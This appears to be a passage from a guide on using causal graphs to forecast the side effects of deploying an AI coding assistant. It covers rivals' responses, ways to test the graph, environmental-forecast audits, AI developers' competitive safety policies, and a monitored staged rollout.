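A fixed arrow can't show how a rival's reaction depends on the company's plans. Suppose that matching the company's new features would cost a rival $2 million. The company could sell the features to everyone or offer them only to its existing customers:

| Company's plan | Rival's loss if it ignores the features | Rival's loss if it matches them, including the cost | Better choice for the rival |
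|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | $3 million | $2.5 million | Match |
| Existing customers only | $0.5 million | $2 million | Ignore |

Under the first plan, the rival would lose many potential buyers, so it matches the plan, and the company's customer losses rise by 0.26%. The second plan threatens few of the rival's sales, so the rival does nothing and the company's customer losses fall by 0.7%. With a fixed arrow, the company would have predicted a rise under both plans. It may still prefer the first plan because it brings in new customers, but it can now compare the two properly.

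To represent this, the company replaces the rival's node with a decision node and adds a value node for what the rival wants. If the rival learns of the plan before deciding, the company draws an arrow from the plan to the rival's decision and can work backwards from the rival's best choice under each plan, as in the table. If the rival doesn't learn of the plan, its choice can't depend on it, and the company has to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

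This kind of graph is called a multi-agent influence diagram. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits Koller and Milch with introducing it as the first combination of Pearl's causal graphs with game theory. The diagram can describe games far too large to write out as a tree of every possible sequence of moves, and it lets analysts split a large game into smaller ones that are easier to solve.

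Structural causal games, which Hammond and colleagues developed later, add the equations of a structural causal model. An analyst can then ask what would happen if a regulator fixed one firm's price, or what would have happened last year if a rival had chosen differently. The analyst also has to specify whether the other firms know about the change when they choose, because firms that know will take it into account.

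Benthall and Lujan's own model is for decisions that recur over time. It can represent a decision maker with limited memory or varying patience, and a modeller can build it from parts and solve each part separately. This is useful for a company that decides every quarter how many features to release. But the paper covers only a single agent and leaves models with several agents to future work, so a company can't yet use it to work out how rivals would respond to one another.

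A graph with decision nodes can also have more than one solution. Suppose pricing software costs money and benefits a petrol station only if its neighbour also uses it. Neither station wants to be the first to buy it, but once both have it, neither wants to give it up as long as the gain exceeds the cost. Both situations are equilibria, and the graph alone can't show which one will occur.

A more basic reason for caution is that calculating an equilibrium assumes each firm anticipates the others' choices and picks its own best reply. The interviews by Montgomery and colleagues suggest that few managers try to do this. Steenkamp and colleagues describe a case in which the second-largest Dutch brand of toilet paper cut its price. The leading brand raised its own price slightly and increased its advertising two months later, even though its own price promotions strongly affected its sales. A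 model of a profit-maximising leader would probably have predicted a price cut.

A decision node is most useful for a few large rivals with a lot at stake, who are likely to study the company's plans closely. For a rival that tends to react by habit, a plain arrow based on its past behaviour may predict its response better.

### When the company doesn't know what a rival wants

The table for the two plans assumed that the rival wants to limit its financial losses. If its managers care more about looking innovative, they might match the features under both plans. The company usually can't see a rival's goals or costs, but it can still use the graph in three ways.

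The simplest is to write out several responses and calculate each one. The list should include different kinds of response as well as different amounts of the same one. For price cuts, the company assumes that a 10% cut by rivals would raise its customer losses by 6%:

| Scenario | Change in customer losses |
|---|---|
| Rivals do nothing | −0.7% |
| Rivals match features at 0.8 | +0.26% |
| Rivals cut prices by 5% | +2.3% |
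| Rivals turn to other customers and release 1% fewer features for these | −1.1% |

The price cut does far more damage than matching, and anyone discussing only the exact matching rate would have missed it. A price cut is probably less likely than matching, since Steenkamp and colleagues found that brands usually retaliate in kind, answering promotions with promotions and advertising with advertising. That evidence comes from supermarkets, though, and a software firm can change its price in an afternoon but needs months to build a new feature.

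To write such scenarios, somebody from the sales department can play the rival. They get only the information the rival would have and say what they would do in its place. This helps people notice that the rival doesn't know the company's plans and has problems of its own.

A second way is to use ranges, as the company did for its other guesses. If the matching rate lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and the effect of rivals' features on losses between 0.2 and 0.6, customer losses could change by anything from −0.58% to +1.1%. Of the four combinations of lowest and highest values, losses rise only in the one where both values are at their highest. Benthall and Lujan's models allow inputs with no probability attached, so a modeller could enter a rival's matching rate as one of these and calculate the result for each value without assuming how likely each is.

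The third way is to calculate a break-even value and ask whether the rival is likely to exceed it, which is often the easiest question to answer. Few people could say whether the matching rate is 0.5 or 0.8, but someone who has watched these rivals for years may be confident that they copy nearly everything. Losses rise if the two uncertain strengths multiplied together exceed about 0.23 (0.07 divided by 0.30), so learning that either one is very small would be enough to rule out a rise. For prices, the break-even is a cut of only about 1.2%, which would cancel the entire forecast reduction in customer losses.

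If the conclusion changes within the plausible range, the company can look for a plan that depends less on how its rivals respond. For example, it could use some of the developers' extra time to reduce defects, an improvement that customers notice but competitors find harder to see and copy.

### What AI developers say about their rivals

Companies that build the most capable AI systems often justify their decisions by what rivals would do. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the promise.

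According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

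These claims describe links in an outcome graph where the pause is the action and the overall risk is the outcome. Much of the argument does not depend on competitors responding to the pause. Rivals who go ahead during a pause may be doing what they would have done without it, in which case the danger from their models is part of the baseline. The pause can raise the overall risk only by reducing the developer's safety research and influence over others, or by causing rivals to move faster or take less care than they otherwise would.

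Suppose, for illustration, that a pause removes 10 units of risk from the developer's own models, while the lost research and influence add 4. The pause then reduces risk by 6 units if rivals don't respond, and increases it only if their response adds more than 6. Someone who believes that the lost research adds 12 units would oppose the pause even if no rival changed anything. Two people could therefore both say that pausing is pointless because of competitors while disagreeing about every link in the graph.

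The passages that PC Gamer and Semafor quote contain no estimate of any of these quantities. A developer that wants to keep training also has an interest in believing that a pause would achieve nothing, though that doesn't make the belief wrong. Anthropic's staff know the market well, and at least one rival would very likely take advantage of a long pause by a leading developer. But their statements are evidence of what Anthropic expects, much like the reviewer's account of her own queue, and give little indication of how large the response would be.

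Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. In the graph, a rule for everyone differs from a pause by one firm because it acts on all the developers' decisions at once. The calculation can therefore largely leave out how the firms covered by the rule would respond, and only developers outside the regulator's reach can still take advantage of the slowdown.

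Rivals also know a company's published policy on competitors when they make their own decisions. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on the subject, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still in the July 2026 version. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Firms rarely announce such responses in advance, and the clause is written evidence for drawing an arrow from a rival's release to OpenAI's safeguards. But it permits a response without requiring one, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is.

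If several developers had clauses like this, one firm's weaker safeguards could lead a second to weaken its own, which would give the first a reason to go further. This is the loop with the multiplier 1/(1 − bc). OpenAI's clause limits this effect, because the company said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two firms can't each be more protective than the other, so if both had made this promise, one would soon have to stop weakening its safeguards or break the promise.

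### Telling a response from a coincidence

Suppose one developer pauses training in March and a rival launches a stronger model in April. Training and testing a large model takes months, so the rival had probably planned the launch before it heard of the pause, rather than in response to it. If the rival instead pauses in April, it may be following the first developer's example, or the same security incident may have alarmed them both. If the incident prompted both pauses, it is a common cause, and the second pause would have happened without the first.

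Timing alone therefore doesn't show a competitor response. Better evidence would be a launch date that the rival moved after the pause, internal messages in which its staff give the pause as the reason for a decision, or a difference in behavior between close rivals and firms that don't compete with the developer. A rival that announces nothing may still have responded by hiring people or buying more computing power, and the results might not be visible for a year.

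The software company has an easier task, because it can find out what its rivals are planning before they hear about its rollout. Many software firms tell customers which features they expect to release over the coming year. If the company saves those announcements now, it can later compare them with what the rivals released and treat only the features missing from the announcements as possible responses.

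## Testing the graph before and after deployment

The software company's graph now has seven nodes, a feedback loop and a link to its rivals, but nobody has tested it. Some tests take an hour or two and need no data. The most convincing one, comparing forecasts with what happens, can't finish until long after the rollout. The costs below are rough guesses for a graph of this size:

| Test | Cost | What a failure looks like |
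|---|---|---|
| Challenge each link | Two hours for three people | Another explanation fits the evidence just as well |
| Try extreme inputs | An afternoon for one analyst | The graph predicts something nobody would believe |
| Vary the strengths | A day for one analyst | A conclusion reverses within the plausible range |
| Have a second group draw the graph | Half a day for five people | An important path appears in only one of the graphs |
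| Check the implied independences | A week with existing records | Two nodes vary together when the graph implies they shouldn't |
| Run the graph on a past change | Two weeks | It gets the direction or the rough size wrong |
| Score dated predictions | An hour to write, a year or more to wait | Someone without the graph forecasts just as well |

Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, likewise checks a model's structure before comparing its behaviour with observations. In *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), he complained that his field had put little effort into validation. The field already had many tests to choose from, since Jay Forrester and Peter Senge had published a list of 17 in 1980.

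In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost timed 12 tests adapted from that list on a published model of pressure inside an injured skull. Varying the model's numbers, the most popular test, took 37 hours, longer than any other, and led to few insights and no changes. Testing extreme values took nine hours and taught them more, including where the model stopped working. They rated the benefits themselves, used only one model, and varied the numbers by hand, which a computer could do much faster, so their times are a poor guide to other models.

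### Challenging each link

Someone who didn't draw the graph takes each arrow and looks for another explanation of the evidence behind it. For example, the evidence that defects lead to customer losses comes from cancellation forms, but a customer leaving for a cheaper product may still tick "faults". The support team can check how many of the customers who ticked "faults" had reported one in the months before they left. If few had, the link is weaker than the forms suggest.

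Units also need checking. "Customer losses" could mean lost customers or lost revenue, which differ greatly if one large customer leaves. Wakeland and Hoarfrost skipped the unit check while building their model. When they later did it, they found missing conversion factors and scaling numbers with no real-world meaning.

### Extreme inputs

Suppose the review queue shrinks by 100%, so that it is always empty. The graph then predicts 51% fewer defects, 50% from the empty queue and 1% from the assistant's warnings. That might be right if the company emptied the queue by hiring many more reviewers, but if reviewers emptied it by approving everything unread, defects would rise sharply. The graph makes the same prediction in both cases because it uses the length of the queue as a proxy for how carefully people read.

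It therefore needs another node, the share of changes that a person reads, which fell at the company that He and colleagues studied.

A second extreme case shows that the strengths don't apply to very large changes. If the assistant alone would raise code changes tenfold, the graph predicts that defects would roughly triple and customer losses would fall by 21%, which nobody in customer support would believe. The company estimated the strengths for changes of around 10%, and it should write that range next to the graph.

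This kind of test can expose a flaw in a model that matches past data well. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas simulated an epidemic that came in waves and treated it as the real world. He then built three models of it with deliberate mistakes. In one, recovered people stayed immune for life, whereas in the simulated world they lost their immunity and could fall ill again, which caused the waves. He adjusted the population growth in this flawed model until it produced similar waves, and it passed the standard comparisons with past data.

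Barlas then set the recovery time so high that nobody recovered. In the simulated world, the number of visibly ill people rose sharply, then fell as they died, because ill people had no children. The flawed model kept producing waves. The other two flawed models also matched the past but failed this test. One of them replaced births with a fixed number of newcomers each month, so people kept arriving no matter how many were ill.

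Barlas could look up the right answer because the "real world" in his test was a simulation. The software company has to ask its reviewers and support staff what they think would happen, so it can catch only the flaws that produce results they recognise as wrong.

### Varying the strengths again

The company's earlier calculations left out the direct arrow from code changes to defects. With that arrow and the rivals included, the forecasts with the loop are:

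| Strength of the direct arrow | Change in defects | Customer losses if rivals do nothing | Customer losses if rivals match at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.3% | −0.63% | +0.11% |
| 0.5 | +5.2% | +0.91% | +1.6% |
| 1.0 | +9.0% | +2.4% | +3.2% |

Defects increase in every row. Customer losses decrease in only one of the six combinations, so the company should stop using customer retention as a reason to buy the assistant.

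The forecast for losses is fragile because it is a small difference between larger effects that nearly cancel. Wakeland and Hoarfrost found the same problem in their model. Skull volume had the most influence because the model subtracted a similar quantity from it, which magnified small errors. The number of feedback loops an input affected was a poor guide to how much it mattered.

### A second group

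Five other employees, who haven't seen the graph, get the same statement of the action and half a day to draw their own. The organiser then matches nodes that mean the same thing, such as "bugs" and "defects", and compares the paths to each outcome.

Suppose a lawyer in the second group draws a path from the rollout to developers pasting customers' data into the assistant, and from there to a breach of contract. The first graph doesn't include the breach, and none of the tests above could have found it, because they all start from nodes already in the graph.

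Some disagreement is normal, since even two language models given the same article produced graphs with only 11 nodes in common. Agreement doesn't prove much if both groups heard the same sales presentation. The second group should include people from departments the first one lacked.

### Independences in the records

Every missing arrow is a claim that data can contradict. In the company's original graph, code changes affect defects only through the review queue. Among weeks with equally long queues, knowing the number of code changes should therefore not help predict the number of defects, a property statisticians call conditional independence.

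The company checks 80 weeks from before the rollout, so that the assistant can't have affected either number. With invented figures, it finds:

| Review queue | Code changes | Number of weeks | Average defects per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Few | 30 | 10 |
| Short | Many | 10 | 13 |
| Long | Few | 10 | 14 |
| Long | Many | 30 | 18 |

Weeks with many changes have three or four more defects than weeks with few, even when the queue is equally long. If defects occur independently, chance would rarely produce gaps this large, so the original graph fails the test.

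The direct arrow from code changes to defects would explain the failure, but so would a deadline that makes developers write more code and write it carelessly. The split into short and long queues is also crude. Among the weeks with long queues, those with many changes probably had the longest queues. The company should repeat the check with narrower bands of queue length before it draws any conclusion.

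Passing this test can be very weak evidence that the graph is right, because each added arrow removes an independence claim that the data could have contradicted. A loop-free graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes implies no independences, so it can't fail the test.

In a larger graph, some checks will always fail. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) reports that graphs drawn by experts can fail surprisingly many, partly because of hidden common causes and partly because the statistical tests raise false alarms. It proposes randomly shuffling the node names, leaving the arrows in place, and counting the failures again. Suppose 6 of 20 independences fail for the expert's graph. If 14 typically fail after shuffling, the expert's graph reflects some knowledge of the system, but if only 7 do, it is hardly better than a graph with random labels.

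The method is for graphs without loops, so the company would have to leave out the arrow from the queue back to code changes. The claim about defects still holds if that arrow is included, because the loop adds no other route from code changes to defects.

### A past change with known results

Two years ago, the company hired contract developers without adding reviewers. Without any slowdown from the queue, they would have raised the number of code changes by 20%. An analyst calculates what the graph would have predicted and only then opens the records:

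| | Code changes | Review queue | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | +15% | +9% | +5% |
| With a direct arrow of 0.5 | +15% | +9% | +12% |
| Records | +14% | +10% | +13% |

The version with the direct arrow does much better. But the contractors didn't know the code, so their changes may have contained more faults than usual, and 0.5 could be too high for the company's own developers.

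It matters that the strengths are set before anyone sees the records, because anyone who adjusts them afterwards can make almost any graph fit, as Barlas did with his epidemic. It also helps to test the graph on a past change that worked differently from the planned one. For example, a month when half the reviewers were ill would test the link from the queue to defects, because the queue would have grown without any extra code being written.

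### How predictions of side effects have fared

Environmental impact statements have provided the longest test of such forecasts. They predict how a project such as a mine or a port will affect its surroundings, and monitoring can later show its actual effects. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) was the first national audit of these predictions. Buckley discarded the many vague predictions and compared the testable, quantified ones with measurements.

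The predictions' average accuracy was 44%, which measures how close they came, not how many were right. Accuracy averaged only 33% where the impact was worse than predicted, compared with 53% where it was as predicted or milder. If accuracy means the smaller figure divided by the larger, 33% means the impact was three times as large as predicted. For a software company with a similar record, a forecast of 5% more defects could mean an increase of anywhere from about 2.5% to 15%.

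The results of a British audit look much more encouraging. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. It could not check 377 of them, but judged 79% of the rest to be accurate or nearly accurate. The auditors relied on site visits, interviews and documents, and "nearly accurate" is a looser standard than a numerical score. Both audits found that many predictions are too vague or too poorly documented to learn from.

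People usually don't check whether the impacts they predicted occurred. Lincoln Smith (1991) wrote in *Environmental impact assessment* that scientists studying aquatic life mostly had to predict impacts without later testing their predictions.

These audits cover forecasts made by many methods, so they show roughly how hard it is to predict side effects, but not whether drawing a graph helps. The effects of an AI deployment are probably harder to forecast than those of a port, because the people affected change their behaviour and suppliers update the product every few months. But a software company can count its defects every week, while an ecologist may wait years for a second survey.

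### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Even when a side effect is obvious afterwards, its cause may be unclear. Conservation workers eradicated the cats on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, because the cats were killing seabirds. Rabbit numbers then rose sharply, and the rabbits stripped much of the vegetation. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, put the cost of further conservation work at more than A$24 million and attributed the damage to the removal of the cats, though that explanation may be too simple.

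Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the use of a rabbit-killing virus had declined at the same time. Workers had released the virus almost every year from 1978. Supplies became irregular in 1999, the last batch was made in 2000, and workers used the remaining stock over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The statistical models used to blame the cats' removal had recorded the virus only as present or absent. When those models covered the whole period from 1974, the virus and rainfall predicted rabbit numbers best, and the cats mattered only if the virus was left out.

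Dowding and colleagues add that rabbits had spread across the island while cats were already there. By 2009 rabbit numbers also seemed to be falling again, although there were no cats and no new virus. Their reply makes it hard to accept that removing the cats alone caused the rabbit increase, but it doesn't rule out that the removal contributed. Cats may have kept rabbit numbers low once the virus had reduced them, and sick, blinded rabbits are easier to catch. Since the cats and the virus disappeared at almost the same time, their effects can't be separated using the records. One co-author also worked for the parks service responsible for the island, and the service had some interest in the outcome.

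The plan for removing the cats foresaw that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus, but it wrongly assumed that the virus would remain available. The software company makes a similar assumption when it treats the number of reviewers as fixed. It should monitor the things its safeguards depend on and avoid introducing an automated reviewer in the same month as the assistant.

Ecologists used signed graphs to predict the effects of the next step, removing the island's rabbits, rats and mice. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011) reproduces the summary of a study by Ben Raymond and colleagues, who combined the results of many possible graphs because they weren't sure how the species affected one another. They predicted that removing all three pests together would help the tall grass and the seabirds recover, while removing only one or two would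 generally leave native species under pressure. They also warned that the mice might survive and that two introduced birds, redpolls and starlings, might spread.

*Macquarie Island*, an account of the operation, reports that the eradication of all three species, including the mice, was declared a success in 2014. This doesn't refute a warning that something might happen, and nobody can score the warning because it had no probability attached. The exercise was still useful for planning because it compared the options and showed managers which birds to watch. An AI deployer can use a graph the same way, but rivals might read the plan and change their behaviour in advance, which island species can't do.

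### Repairing one error and watching the next

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* argues that AI regulation is too new, and its data too fragmented, for the long-term comparisons that universities can make with student records. Inside an AI system, though, researchers can test a causal link directly by changing one step and rerunning the rest.

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) built a graph of errors made by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and sometimes work in groups. Each node is a kind of error, such as breaking a required format or losing track of earlier information. They started from records of failed tasks in which people or language models had marked the errors. They drew a possible link from error A to error B if A usually came first and B was more common in tasks that contained A. In one dataset of 148 tasks, this gave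 27 links, which a statistical procedure reduced to 13 candidates.

To test a candidate, a language model rewrote the step containing error A so that the error disappeared. The agent then continued from there, with every outside tool returning the same result as before. Other language models judged whether A had really gone and whether B still occurred:

effect of A on B = share of tasks with B originally − share of tasks with B after the repair

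Hou and colleagues kept a link if its effect was large enough. One such link ran from formatting errors to mishandled context, so fixing the formatting errors should prevent some of the context errors.

The test can overstate the effect of a repair. The researchers chose tasks in which B had occurred, and an agent that runs again may avoid B by luck, even without a repair. The formula compares the repaired run with the original one, so it includes that luck in the measured effect. Running the same tasks again without the repair would show how much luck contributes. The test also holds the tools' results fixed, so it misses any harm that A causes by sending a tool the wrong request.

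The best graph for finding errors usually included links that appeared in the records but had not been tested. This larger graph raised the language model GPT-oss-120B from 26 to 37 on a score that combines how many errors it finds with how many of its reports are correct, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 to 30 on the same tasks. Hou and colleagues warn that the extra links may suggest that one error leads to another without causal evidence. They use the larger graph to look for errors and only the tested links to decide what to repair.

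The software company can likewise treat a link seen only in its records as worth checking but as weak grounds for spending money. To test the link from the queue to defects, it could lend extra reviewers to two teams for three months and see whether their defects fall. It would also need to track similar teams without extra reviewers, to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### A monitoring plan for the rollout

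The company now plans to roll out licences in stages instead of giving everyone one in March. Three of the ten teams, chosen at random, start in March, three more in June, and the rest the following January if nothing has gone wrong. Choosing whole teams means the comparison includes each queue's effects.

Each important link gets one indicator, one expected delay and one stopping value:

| Link | Indicator | Expected delay | Stopping value |
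|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout → code changes | Merged changes per developer | 3 months | Less than 3% above other teams after 6 months |
| Code changes → review queue | Wait for a first comment from a person | 2 weeks | 20% longer than in other teams for 4 weeks |
| Review queue → defects | Share of changes that a person reads | 1 month | Below 80% |
| Code changes → defects | Defects traced to each team's code | 1 to 3 months | 25% above other teams over 3 months |
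| Defects → customer losses | Cancellations soon after a reported fault | 3 to 6 months | 10% above forecast for 2 quarters |
| Features → customer losses | Cancellations that mention a missing feature | 9 months | No fall after 15 months |
| Features → rivals' features | Rivals' releases that they hadn't announced beforehand | 6 to 12 months | Matching above the break-even rate |

If a measure reaches its stopping value, no more teams get licences until somebody has found the cause. Teams that already have licences can keep them, since taking them away would be a new action with its own side effects. The company writes down the stopping values before March and names a person who can halt the rollout, because managers who have already paid for the licences will explain away a bad month.

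The delays prevent the opposite mistake of giving up before the new features have had time to reduce customer losses. If they still haven't fallen after 15 months, the company should stop counting on that benefit.

Indicators near the start of a path matter most in the first stage. Suppose the company has 100 defects a month, so three teams produce about 90 in three months. Even if the assistant had no effect, the defect rates of the licensed and unlicensed teams could easily differ by up to 25% by chance. The forecast rise is between 1.3% and 9%, so the first stage can reveal a much larger rise but can't confirm the forecast. Waiting times for review are measured across thousands of changes and should show a problem much sooner. Customer losses still can't be compared by team.

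### Scoring the forecast

In February, the company also writes down predictions with dates and probabilities. One way to score them is:

score = (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The results here are invented:

| Prediction | Probability | Came true? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
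| By the end of May, reviews take longer in licensed teams than in others | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| By the end of November, licensed teams have merged at least 5% more changes per developer than others | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| By the end of November, licensed teams have more defects per developer than others | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| A year after the full rollout, customer losses are below the sales department's earlier forecast | 30% | No | 0.09 |

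The average is about 0.17, which is better than guessing, though four predictions are too few to prove anything. The manager should also give probabilities for the same statements without looking at the graph. If she scores as well as the graph, then the graph hasn't improved the forecast, though it may still have helped people discuss the rollout.

Which predictions held and which failed is more informative than their average accuracy. Defects rose as predicted, but licensed developers merged less extra code than expected, so the extra code may not explain the defects. The assistant's code might contain more faults, or reviewers might need longer to understand it. A company that had predicted only the number of defects would have taken the result as confirmation of its graph, and might have hired reviewers to solve the wrong problem.

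### What the EU's code asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 includes a related task for companies that build the most capable AI models. The code is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter must model systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They must set out the pathways by which each risk could become real, using methods that are at least state of the art and drawing on risk scenarios and test results. They must also estimate the risks and keep monitoring models after release.

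An outcome graph is one way to set out such pathways, though the code doesn't prescribe any particular kind of diagram. This chapter doesn't apply to a firm that only buys a coding assistant, and the firm's review queue is not a systemic risk. The firm can still ask which pathways the supplier modelled and what the supplier has monitored since launch.

### Judging someone else's graph

A buyer, a regulator or a board member who receives a finished graph can ask:

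- What exactly is the action, and what would happen without it?
- Which outcomes are on the graph even though the deployer wasn't aiming for them, and do any of them affect people outside the organisation?
- What does somebody do differently at each arrow, and has anyone tested the link by changing something?
- Where are the loops, the delays and the rivals' responses, and why did the authors leave out any that are missing?
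- What does the graph predict if its main input falls to zero or rises tenfold?
- Which conclusions reverse if the least certain strengths double or halve?
- What result would show that the graph is wrong, by what date, and who can stop the deployment if it appears?
- How accurate were the same people's earlier forecasts?
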